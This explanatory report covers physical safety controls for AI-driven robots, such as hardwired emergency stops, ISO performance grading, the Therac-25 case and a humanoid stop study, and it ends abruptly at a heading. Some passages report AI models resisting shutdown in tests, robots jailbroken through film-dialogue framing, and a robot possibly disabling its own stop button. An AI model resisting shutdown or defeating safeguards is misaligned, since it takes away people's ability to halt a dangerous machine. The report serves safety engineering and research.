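# Tethers, Remote Computing and Hardware Cutoffs as Controls on AI-Driven Machines

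## What are these controls, and what are they meant to stop?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that moves a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a drone or a driverless car. Until recently most robots ran fixed programs, but a growing number now run on general AI models that work out the movements from a request in ordinary language. Developers can try to make the model behave well through training and instructions. They can also limit the machine from outside the model in four common ways. A tether is a cable or line that connects the machine to a fixed point and carries power, data or mechanical load. Off-board compute means that some or all of the AI runs on computers outside the machine. A power cutoff is a switch that cuts power to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that turn a command into motion. A geofence is a boundary, set in coordinates, that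 the machine should not cross.

Factories have used fences and cutoffs for decades, but the machines are changing and there are more of them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. They also point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, and acting as intended 99% of the time, makes 100 mistakes a day. Programming a robot also takes less skill than it used to. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a small trial with eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, the team with an AI model to help got a robot dog through its tasks in about half the time the other team took.

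Safety work on AI-driven machines has not kept up with their development. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover many of the new risks, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, describes the field as "still in its infancy". *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit, PAISI, reports that robot AI companies have raised over $18.7 billion, while dedicated safety funding "rounds to zero". PAISI is looking for donors, so its estimate needs some caution, but the imbalance is hardly in doubt.

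### From a command to a motion

Google DeepMind's models can control Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, in response to a command such as "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two models that share the highest level of control. One reasons about the scene, splits the job into steps and tracks progress. The other is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and words and outputs movements.

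The motion planner then turns "reach the can" into a path. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a design in which the planner issues waypoints, each with target joint positions, a gripper setting and a duration. A smaller network then fills in the actions between them. Other robots have no separate planner, and the main model produces the path directly.

The low-level controller makes the joints follow the planned path. *WB-WAM* (2026) gives the rates for one humanoid, a Unitree G1. The model predicts 32 steps of movement, and the robot carries out the first 20 in one second. The model then predicts again from a new camera image, so each image governs a full second of motion. During that second, a tracking program adjusts the body 50 times and another loop sends 500 commands to the motors. The lowest layer in Figure's humanoid sends 1,000 commands a second, according to *Introducing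 Helix 02*.

Each command goes to a motor drive, the electronics that feed current into a motor. The drive draws that current from the power supply, either a battery or the mains. Some machines run on compressed air or hydraulic fluid instead, but electric ones are by far the most common in industry. Electric machines also stop faster and more safely in an emergency, according to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

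A high-level command to a machine may refer to objects such as a watering can and a green bin, but it is translated into faster, lower-level commands until only electric current is left. A control that acts on the current is crude because it can't distinguish a good movement from a bad one. This also makes it hard to fool, since describing the task differently doesn't change what happens when the current stops.

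Even the lowest layer of Figure's system, which commands the joints, is a neural network. In designs like those in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, the network that generates the actions often receives the images and the instruction as well as the plan, and its training doesn't force it to rely on the plan. Someone who inspects only the plan may therefore miss what the robot is about to do.

The four controls break this chain in different places. A power cutoff acts at the bottom, between the supply and the motors. A person can trigger it by hand, as an emergency stop, or a device such as a door switch can trigger it automatically. Engineers classify these stops by whether power is cut immediately or only after braking, and they grade the circuits for reliability. Where a tether acts depends on its type. A power cable feeds the drives, a data cable carries the instructions, and a line under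 tension holds the body itself. Off-board compute acts at the top, because whoever runs the outside computer can halt the model. A geofence usually acts in the middle, as software that compares the machine's measured position with a stored boundary and blocks any movement across it. Its reliability depends on the position reading and the software.

A break in the connection to the AI model also takes longer to affect the motors than a break closer to them. The humanoid in *SENTINEL* (2025) combines a tether with remote computing, since its model runs on an external graphics card connected by a wire. The card takes 26 milliseconds to compute new movements, and the robot continues with the ones it already has in the meantime. The robot arm in *vla.cpp* (2026) receives 25 actions at a time and carries them out at 20 per second, then waits for more. If the connection fails just after a batch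 arrives, the arm still has 1.25 seconds of movement left to carry out.

### Three dangers

An AI-driven machine can do harm because it malfunctions, because a person misuses or hijacks it, or because the AI model pursues something its operators do not want, which AI researchers call misalignment. Perlo and colleagues classify misaligned behavior as an accident, along with hardware faults. PAISI lists it separately, which is better for judging physical controls because a misaligned model, unlike a broken sensor, might try to get around a switch.

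Malfunctions include failed components, unexpected movements and program errors. A model's honest mistakes belong here too, as when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table (an example from Perlo and colleagues). What these have in common is that they are blind, and engineers exploit this by duplicating the parts that matter. The chance that two switches, A and B, both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

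If two switches each fail once in a thousand demands and their faults are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million. But an intruder who has learned to disable one switch can probably disable an identical second switch the same way, so the second adds almost nothing. The intruder also chooses when to disable the first switch, so its failure is no longer a matter of chance. (A single fault can also disable both switches without an intruder, for example when water gets into a box that houses them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.) A safety circuit's reliability figure is based on random faults, so it is a poor guide to how the circuit will withstand deliberate attempts to disable it. This is the main reason a control built against malfunctions may fail against an intruder or a misaligned model.

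Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports tests in which AI-driven robots refused plainly malicious commands but followed hazardous ones that the researchers had presented as film dialogue. Other attacks bypass the AI altogether, so they can succeed however well the model behaves. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe one in which an intruder joins the robot's internal network and sends a false speed command, which drives an actuator past its safe limits.

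On July 28, 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, partly because hostile actors might take control of them remotely. The decision also reflected worries about supply chains, so it doesn't show how often robots are hijacked. However, Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* mentions a flaw in several Unitree models that lets an attacker take full control of a robot via Bluetooth and can spread from one robot to the next.

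The evidence on misalignment is thinner, and most of what bears on these controls comes from software tests in which AI models avoided shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a skeptical review, examines the most comprehensive of these tests, by Schlatter and colleagues. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Most of the results for the other twelve models, if anything, suggest that resistance is not widespread. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces shutdown avoidance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided effort to finish the task. The behavior disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority.

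That is reassuring about motives, but motive matters less for a physical control. A robot that pushes a person's hand away from the stop button has defeated the control, even if it does so only to finish the washing-up. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety laboratory, worry that a dexterous machine could reach and remove its own safeguards. They offer this as an intuition rather than a finding.

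In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with hardware failures and falls, and fewer with cybersecurity. Feng and colleagues treat the newer concerns as additions to the mechanical ones, so a robot with a very capable model still needs its interlocks.

### Four tests

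Whether a control holds depends, then, on what it has to hold against. For any of the three dangers, four questions settle the matter:

1. Is the control independent of the system it controls?
2. Can it really stop the motion?
3. Does the machine end in a safe state?
4. Will people leave the control working?

A control is independent if it still works when everything in the controlled system, from the sensors to the model, has gone wrong. According to Parada, Google's planning model can detect a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. This may well prevent many accidents, but it is not an independent control, because the stop depends on the same model that may be mistaken. Barez wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The brake meets that standard, but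 the zones do so only if something other than the robot's AI locates the people.

An independent cutoff is no use if the machine keeps moving. Unplugging a charging cable does not stop a robot with a full battery. OSHA warns of energy that remains in capacitors, springs and pressurized cylinders, and a heavy arm moving at speed still has momentum when its power is cut.

Stopping a machine does not always make it safe. A safe state is a condition in which the stopped machine harms nobody. Some machines, which engineers call fail-passive, reach it by losing power. But a hydraulic arm that loses pressure can drop onto a worker, and a two-legged robot that needs power to balance will fall over. In a home, the safe state may be hard even to define. Alt and colleagues regard the case of a robot in a kitchen with a child as an open problem, because there are too many possible situations to list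 in advance.

The question about people is there because safeguards slow work down. A worker in a hurry may tape down the switch on a gate that stops the line whenever it opens. Deliberately disabling or bypassing a safeguard is called defeating it. A control that passes the other three tests when it is installed may no longer protect anyone a month later if workers have defeated it.

### An arm behind a fence

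The simplest case is an electric robot arm, bolted to the floor inside a fence, that moves parts from one conveyor to another. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for workplace safety, the fence's door usually has an interlock, a device that prevents motion unless a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that the door is shut, so opening it triggers a switch that turns the power off.

If a joint sensor fails and the arm swings out at full speed, the fence and door switch still work, because neither is connected to the sensor or to the program that relies on it. The steel fence separates the arm from everyone outside. If somebody opens the door, the switch cuts power to the motors and brakes hold the joints. The arm stops, perhaps after dropping a part on an empty floor. Staff have little reason to tamper with the door, because the arm does its work with nobody inside the fence. The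 fenced arm therefore passes all four tests against a malfunction.

A fence works less well when the danger changes. It can enclose everything a robot arm could reach, but software limits on the arm's movement now give builders more freedom over where to put the fence, and robot cells have become smaller. A fence that stands inside the arm's full reach depends on those limits, so it is no longer an independent control. An intruder who can rewrite the limits can make the arm reach past the fence.

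People also get past fences, and a robot can kill them without malfunctioning. Another ISHN article describes a death on January 19, 2001. A 29-year-old man who had just changed the mold in an injection-molding machine climbed onto a guard and leaned over the machine, apparently to look for tools he had left inside. A gantry robot in the middle of its cycle struck him on the head and killed him.

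A sturdy fence at full reach can contain any movement a model could command from a bolted arm, because the arm's links have a fixed length and its base stays put. The fence might not stop something the arm throws. Barez argues that nobody can build a cage around a machine whose behavior emerges in real time, which is too strong a claim for the bolted arm but a much stronger argument about machines that walk, drive or fly among people. Alt and colleagues point out that most robot jobs involving contact still require a fence or something like it, and that the fence rules out the close work alongside people that more capable AI makes possible.

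## How does a hardwired power cutoff work, and how reliable is it?

In January 1979, a machine that fetched parts from a storage rack killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. The Computer History Museum, in *What Happened on January 25th*, calls him the first human killed by a robot. Litton Industries had built the system, which used one-ton transfer vehicles to move parts in and out of the rack. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), dated the death to January 26 and said Williams had entered the third level to look into a malfunction. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, instead writes that he was fetching parts by hand because of a fault in the inventory system. A vehicle that was still running struck him from behind and crushed him, and nobody found his body for half an hour.

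A jury awarded his estate $10 million against Litton, which later settled for less. The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton replied that Ford had promised to keep employees out of the storage area unless a lock-out system was on. Such a system protects people only if someone remembers to use it. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that Litton could not recover the money from Ford without an express agreement, so the court never had to decide whether the lock-out had been off.

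An interlock disconnects a machine when someone opens its guard, so workers don't have to remember to do it themselves. Factories already used interlocks widely on presses, saws and conveyors, according to *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), which Boeing engineers prepared for NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute. Robot builders adopted the fence with an interlocked gate, but two early deaths exposed a weakness in it. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died after he climbed over a fence and accidentally started the robot inside. Unhooking the fence would have disconnected the robot, but his colleagues did not know that opening it would stop the machine.

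Three years later a die-casting operator in Michigan got past a safety rail with an interlocked gate, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety post meant to restrict the arm's movement. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* reports that the company then replaced the rail with a chain link fence. Nothing suggests that the interlock failed in either case. Neither man went through the gate, and a gate switch protects people only if there is no other way in.

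### From the button to the motors

An emergency stop uses the same kind of circuit as a gate. Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) gives a standard design for a single motor.

The button contains two electrical contacts, each on its own wire. Both are closed while the machine runs, so a small current flows through each. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart mechanically, even if heat has welded them together. The machine runs only while current flows, so a broken wire or a dead power supply also stops it.

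Both wires lead to a safety controller, which is a relay in simple machines and a small purpose-built computer in larger ones. If the current in either wire stops, the controller switches off its outputs. If something heavy crushes the cable and presses the two wires together, current can bypass an open contact and keep flowing. The controller detects this short circuit between the wires and treats it as a fault.

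The outputs feed two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the motor's supply line. A coil holds each contactor closed against a spring, so when the controller's output goes off, the spring opens the switch. The contactors are wired in series, so either one can cut the motor's power by itself. On most robot arms, electricity also holds the brakes open, and springs clamp them shut when the power goes off.

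Each contactor also has a small extra contact that cannot close while the main one is closed, and the controller checks it before allowing a restart. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the motor when somebody presses the button. The welded contactor's extra contact stays open, so the controller blocks a restart. This reveals the fault while the other contactor can still cut the power.

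NIOSH describes an accident on a press that lacked this duplication. The press was supposed to run only while both of its palm buttons were pressed, but on October 4, 1967, it came down on a worker's left hand. The case of a switch in the left-hand control had broken, so the right-hand button alone could start the press. Siemens also describes a cheaper emergency-stop circuit with one channel and one contactor, which it rates two grades lower. A single welded contact could defeat the stop in that circuit.

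The cutoff does not depend on the AI model. The model can keep sending commands to the joints hundreds of times a second, but the drives have no current to carry them out. The circuit stays independent only if the stop signal does not pass through the robot's own computer. Siemens notes that the contactors interrupt the energy that could cause movement but do not disconnect the machine from its power source, so parts of the cabinet stay live. An electrician therefore needs a separate isolating switch, and a padlock to keep it off.

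### Ways of stopping

The simplest stop, which engineers call category 0, cuts the power at once. The machine then coasts to a halt or its brakes stop it. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine to a standstill before the power is cut. This is often quicker and gentler for a heavy arm at speed, because the motors can brake hard along the planned path, but it relies on the drives to brake properly. A common precaution is a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped.

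Category 2 uses the same controlled braking but leaves the power on afterwards. That suits a short interruption, such as a worker loading a part, since the arm holds its position and resumes quickly. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop the motors still have current, and a faulty command could move them. (A walking humanoid needs power just to stay upright, which is why Siemens researchers who built a safety system around one did not use category 0.)

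Many newer drives can stop a motor without opening a contactor. A drive feeds its motor by switching power transistors on and off in a precise pattern. Safe torque off, a function inside the drive, blocks the switching signals through two separate channels, and without them the motor cannot produce a turning force. Nothing wears out from frequent use, and the machine restarts faster because the drive stays connected to the mains. But safe torque off is a category 0 stop with no braking of its own, so an arm holding up a heavy load will drop it unless a mechanical brake takes over.

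Even a perfect circuit leaves the machine moving for a moment. If a worker can open a gate and reach the arm before it stops, the interlock has come too late. Siemens describes gates with a lock that holds until the dangerous movement has ended. Where there is no gate, a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, can trigger the stop, and it has to stand far enough away. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula for the distance:

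S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, fixed at 1,600 millimeters per second for someone walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before it is detected, and equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimeters of the smallest object the curtain detects. If a robot arm stops half a second after detection and the curtain detects objects of 30 millimeters, the curtain must stand 800 + 128 = 928 millimeters from the danger. Every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimeters to that distance.

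An emergency stop must also latch, meaning the button stays in until someone releases it by hand. Without a latch, the stop would end as soon as the person let go, perhaps with a colleague still inside the fence. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it by pressing a separate start button. At the highest grades, the controller accepts that press only if it detects a change in the start signal, so a worker can't jam the start button down to save time. Siemens adds that a person at the machine has to release the stop, so nobody should be able to restart the machine from a remote console before the hazard has gone.

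The mechanical latch may be the most useful feature of the circuit for an AI-driven machine, because an AI model that controls only the robot's software has no command that releases it. A robot with hands and access to the button might be able to release it physically.

Rules for gates are looser. A machine may restart automatically when a gate closes if that poses no risk, for example where the opening is too small for a person to climb through. NIOSH recommends a manual reset whenever there is doubt, because an automatic reset may restore energy unexpectedly.

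The emergency stop is still a backup, because someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and a person pinned by a robot may be unable to. Siemens tells designers that an emergency stop does not count as a way of reducing risk, so the fence and its interlocked gate have to do that.

### How engineers grade the circuit

The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function from a to e. This grade, called the performance level (PL), depends mainly on PFHD, the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it would leave the machine running when it should stop, so faults that stop the machine unnecessarily do not count. The last column converts each grade into years of continuous running.

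| Performance level | PFHD | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

Engineers calculate the PFHD from the circuit's structure, the life of its parts, how many faults it detects and how well it resists failures of several parts from a single cause. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) explain the method for the 2015 edition of the standard in *Functional safety of machine controls*. They work at the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, which has examined such circuits with industry since 1985.

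A circuit's structure limits the PL it can reach. The standard sorts structures into categories B and 1 to 4, which are unrelated to the stop categories. Category B, a single channel of ordinary parts, can reach PL b at most. Category 1 is a single channel of parts with a long record in safety work, and it can reach PL c. Microprocessors are generally too complex to qualify as such parts. Category 2 adds automatic tests and can reach PL d, but a fault that arises between tests may go unnoticed until someone needs the stop. Circuits in categories 3 and 4 still work after any single fault, usually because they have two channels. Those in category 4 must also either detect the fault by the next time the stop is needed or keep working as undetected faults build up.

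The life of a part enters as its mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD. Manufacturers of contactors and other mechanical switches can't give this directly, since such parts wear out with use and not with the calendar. They give B10D instead, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. The conversion is

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year).

A contactor with a B10D of 1.3 million has an MTTFD of about 1,480 years if it switches once an hour around the clock, but only 25 years if it switches once a minute. The right rating for the same circuit can therefore change greatly when the factory gets busier, which is why Siemens warns users to check the assumed switching frequency.

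Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself. The confirmation signal from the contactors raises it, and 99% counts as high. Without detection, two channels are much weaker than they look, because one may fail unnoticed and leave the machine running for years on the other. NIOSH warned in 1981 that a hidden failure can turn a fail-safe design into one that fails catastrophically.

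The last factor is resistance to common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. ISO 13849-1 scores a circuit on a checklist of precautions, such as separating the two channels' cables so that nothing can crush both, and requires at least 65 points. A related standard, IEC 62061, uses a factor β, the share of dangerous failures that affect both channels at once. A typical cautious value is 10%. For two switches that each fail once in a thousand demands, this raises the chance that both fail from one in a million to about one in 10,000, so adding the second switch makes the stop about ten times safer instead of a thousand times.

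### A worked example

Ding and colleagues at Siemens reproduce the company's figures for a reference emergency stop. It has the structure described above: a button with two contacts, a safety controller and two monitored contactors that make a category 0 stop.

| Part of the circuit | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (the button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (the controller) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
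| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The stop fails if any of the three parts fails, and because the probabilities are tiny, engineers can add them. Under ISO 13849-1, the total is about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running. That is well within the limit for PL e.

An average of one dangerous failure per 15,500 years of operation gives a circuit about a 1 in 780 chance of failing dangerously over 20 years, the service life designers commonly assume. A company running 1,000 of these circuits day and night should expect one dangerous failure about every 15 years. Such a failure can cause injury only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found.

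About two-thirds of the total comes from the controller and its input and output modules. The contactors, which switch the power using moving parts, contribute only a fifth because there are two of them and the controller checks both.

For the same hardware, the IEC 62061 column gives a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous failure in about 9,200 years. The two estimates for the contactors differ by a factor of five. Both methods put the circuit in their top grade, so the disagreement has no practical effect, but the estimates are not precise enough to distinguish 15,500 years from 15,000. Hauke and colleagues say that nobody can determine the probability exactly. ISO's technical report on the calculation, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026), offers more flexible models, but ISO lists constant failure rates among their assumptions, which is a poor fit for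 old switches that have begun to wear out.

### What the figure leaves out

The calculation covers only random faults, so it misses design errors. If an engineer wires the gate switch to the wrong motor, every component may work perfectly for decades, but the switch will never stop the right machine. The standard's rules for specification, review and testing make such errors less likely, but nobody can credibly estimate by how much.

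The Therac-25 is the best-known case of a reassuring reliability figure that missed a design error. Between June 1985 and January 1987, this radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

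The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam directly, or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The danger was that the strong beam could reach a patient without the target in the way. On the older Therac-20, hardware interlocks blocked the beam unless the parts were in position. AECL left most of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks.

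At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment while the machine was set up for a lethal one. In Yakima, Washington, in 1987, the cause was a counter that could hold only 256 values. The software skipped a check on the position of the equipment each time the counter rolled over to zero, and the operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment.

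The Therac-20 had some of the same software faults, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the faults only blew fuses.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and said the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued, and the eventual repairs included a separate hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

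A reliable cutoff can include a computer if that computer is separate from the one running the machine. The Siemens reference circuit earns the top grade with a computer that does only safety work. On the Therac-25, the same computer set up the beam and checked whether it was safe to fire, so one mistake could affect both. Google's planning model has the same weakness, because it is also meant to stop the robot when someone comes too close.

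PFHD also doesn't measure the risk that people will disable the safeguard. NIOSH describes a factory where a manager had the safety doors removed from a machine that trimmed plastic bottles, because the doors made jams slower to clear. A worker later reached in to free a bottle, and the machine started and injured her hand. The doors had been attached with a rod and eight bolts, and their failure rate played no part in the injury. Surveys of disabled safeguards suggest that such cases are common.

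Deliberate attack is missing too. An intruder can't reach a circuit made only of a button, a relay and contactors over the network, and would have to get to the cabinet. A programmable safety controller with a network connection is more exposed, because an intruder may be able to change its program. Separate documents cover deliberate attacks. DIN (2025), the German standards body, describes a document on machine safety controls that deals with "intentional malicious actions". Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), writing about the revision of ISO 12100, the basic machine safety standard, expect designers to choose their safeguards first and then protect them from corruption. They list the emergency stop signal among the things that need protection.

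### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 13849-1 grades circuits for any machine. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, sets the requirements for industrial robots and replaces the 2011 edition. Its companion, ISO 10218-2, covers the finished installation, including fences and gates.

The standard has separate requirements for emergency stops, which a person triggers, protective stops, which safeguards such as a gate switch trigger, and normal stops, which are for everyday use. It also covers the interlock that prevents an unintended restart, and it sets out how manufacturers must measure stopping time and distance. These measurements are needed to work out where to put a light curtain.

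The standard covers speed functions that monitor a limit, check that a stationary robot stays still, and cap the time or distance the robot needs to stop. The space limits it recognizes are mechanical stops, electromechanical switches, software limits and dynamic limits, which can change while the robot works. A software limit depends on the software working correctly, unlike a steel block at the end of an axis. The standard therefore treats it as a safety function, with requirements for performance and fault detection that an ordinary line of code in the robot's program would not meet.

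Unlike the 2011 edition, the new edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It also incorporates rules for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" because it holds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe around people when its gripper is empty can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

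Cybersecurity is also new, but is covered only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The harmonized standards with the detailed rules for the EU's new machinery regulation were still in preparation in July 2026, so DGUV's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026), a set of test principles from the German accident insurers, relies on a draft standard for protecting machines against corruption.

ISO 10218-1, the best-developed robot safety standard, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It leaves out household products, medical robots, flying robots and service robots in public places. For an arm on a mobile platform, it covers the arm but not the hazards of the platform's movement. Most new AI-driven machines either move around or are meant for places open to the public, so a maker can follow the standard and still have no requirements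 for the part that walks or drives.

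## What if cutting the power makes the machine fall?

An electric robot arm stays where it is when the emergency stop cuts its power, because brakes hold its joints. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because a program reads its sensors and corrects its joints many times a second. If the motors lose power in the middle of a step, the robot falls and may land on the person who pressed the button.

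The standards for safety circuits assume that a machine is safe once its power is gone. But a walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its controller, sensors, motors and battery keep working. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens researchers who reproduced the reference emergency stop, call this problem the fail-passive gap.

An emergency stop is meant for when a robot's software has gone wrong, but a two-legged robot depends on that software to keep it upright while it stops. How much this matters depends on which part has failed. Suppose an AI model plans the robot's tasks and a separate program keeps it balanced. If the model sends the robot toward a person, the stop signal can go straight to the balance program, which halts the robot whatever the model commands. If the balance program is at fault, the stop relies on the same program that is causing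 the danger. A robot that uses one neural network both to move its arms and to keep its balance has no separate balance program to carry out the stop.

Cutting the power still stops the motors, but it makes the robot fall. That may be acceptable in an empty room, or when a faulty controller is swinging the arms at someone. A builder therefore has to decide how the robot should first try to stop, and whether to keep the hard cutoff as a last resort.

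### A humanoid inside certified equipment

Ding and colleagues tested how far ordinary safety equipment could close the gap. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 meters, where it picked up a one-inch cube, carried it between two stations along a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor closed off most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain covered the open side.

If somebody interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi. The message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds safety checks to an ordinary network. A sequence number exposes lost or repeated messages, and a checksum exposes corrupted ones. A watchdog timer stops the robot if no valid message arrives in time, so losing the Wi-Fi link stops it just as a broken wire would in a hardwired circuit.

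On the robot, a program that imitates an industrial controller receives the message and commands the walking program to halt. The robot then stands still with its power on. It can't resume until an operator clears the open side or releases the button, and acknowledges the stop on a control screen.

Engineers can use established methods to grade everything up to the radio message, and equipment of this class can reach PL e. After the message arrives, two monitored contactors perform the last step in Siemens' reference circuit, but the G1 cell relies on an ordinary Linux computer and the robot's proprietary walking program. Nobody has established how often these fail dangerously or how many of their faults they detect, so engineers cannot calculate a PFHD for the stop as a whole. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system reaches PL e.

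The program that receives the stop message also shares a computer with the walking program. An intruder who controlled that computer could presumably discard the message. The safety system would then have no way to stop the robot, because it has no relay or contactor to cut the power.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1, but the G1 keeps its power on to stay standing, as in category 2, which the rules don't allow for an emergency stop. They leave the category open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally and whether its power ever goes off.

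### How long the robot takes to stop

The G1 study divides the time from detection to standstill into six parts. The researchers took some of these times from data sheets or settings and measured the rest, including the last.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| The safety input registers the signal | 4 to 10 |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 |
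| The radio message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 (watchdog limit: 192) |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

The largest figures, including 39 milliseconds for the radio, add up to 1.12 seconds, and Ding and colleagues give the worst case as about 1.1. The equipment that engineers can certify accounts for only a tenth of a second of that, and the robot accounts for the rest. But a message can take up to 192 milliseconds without setting off the watchdog, so it is safer to plan for a total of about 1.27 seconds.

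Most of the delay comes from walking. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the floor, because it has a wide base. If one foot is in the air, the controller generally has to put it down where it will catch the moving body before the robot can stop. Braking too hard can also tip a walking robot over, whereas for a bolted arm a faster stop is nearly always safer.

The researchers also broke the link on purpose. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the wired network line, and stopped the safety controller's processor, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling.

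This is good evidence that a humanoid can survive a lost connection, but 12 trials can't show that it almost always will. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still have a 7% chance of not falling in 12 independent trials. The slowest of these stops also took longer than the 1.1 seconds the study uses as its worst case.

Much of the test plan has yet to be carried out. It lists eight situations, including a person entering while the robot walks or handles the cube, with a target of 20 to 30 trials for each. Ding and colleagues leave the false-alarm rate, the effect of repeated restarts, the number of lost radio packets the link can tolerate and the stopping distance at different speeds to a follow-up study. None of the eight situations involves a failure of the walking program itself, even though a humanoid's stop is weakest against that fault.

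### How far away people must stay

A slow stop can still protect people if they are far enough away when it begins. The formula for placing a light curtain, S = K × T + C, comes from the standard ISO 13855. For an arm that stopped in half a second, it gave 928 millimeters. For the G1, the first term alone is

K × T = 1,600 mm/s × 1.1 s = 1,760 mm.

That is 1.76 meters, more than the cell's shorter side. With the same curtain as in the earlier example, C adds another 128 millimeters.

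The formula also treats the danger as fixed in one place, whereas a humanoid may be walking toward the curtain just as someone walks through it. Ding and colleagues therefore add the robot's speed to the person's. If v is the robot's speed, the distance becomes

S = (K + v) × T + C.

The table shows the result for a robot walking at half a meter per second, a speed assumed for illustration. The figure in the last row is slightly too high because the robot slows down before it stops.

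| Distance needed | T = 1.1 s | T = 1.27 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking (K × T) | 1.76 m | 2.03 m |
| With the allowance for reach (C) | 1.89 m | 2.16 m |
| With the robot walking toward the person | 2.44 m | 2.80 m |

If the open side is one of the cell's long sides, no point in the cell is far enough from it, so the curtain has to stand some distance outside the cell. If the open side is a short one, the robot has to stay near the far end. Ding and colleagues propose limiting the robot's speed and the positions of its stations, but give no figure for S. A company that buys a humanoid because it fits into spaces built for people may need more empty floor around it than the robot itself occupies.

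The distance is also reliable only if the robot always stops within the assumed time. If the walking program takes two seconds instead of one, a person who started at the calculated distance can reach the robot while it is still moving.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

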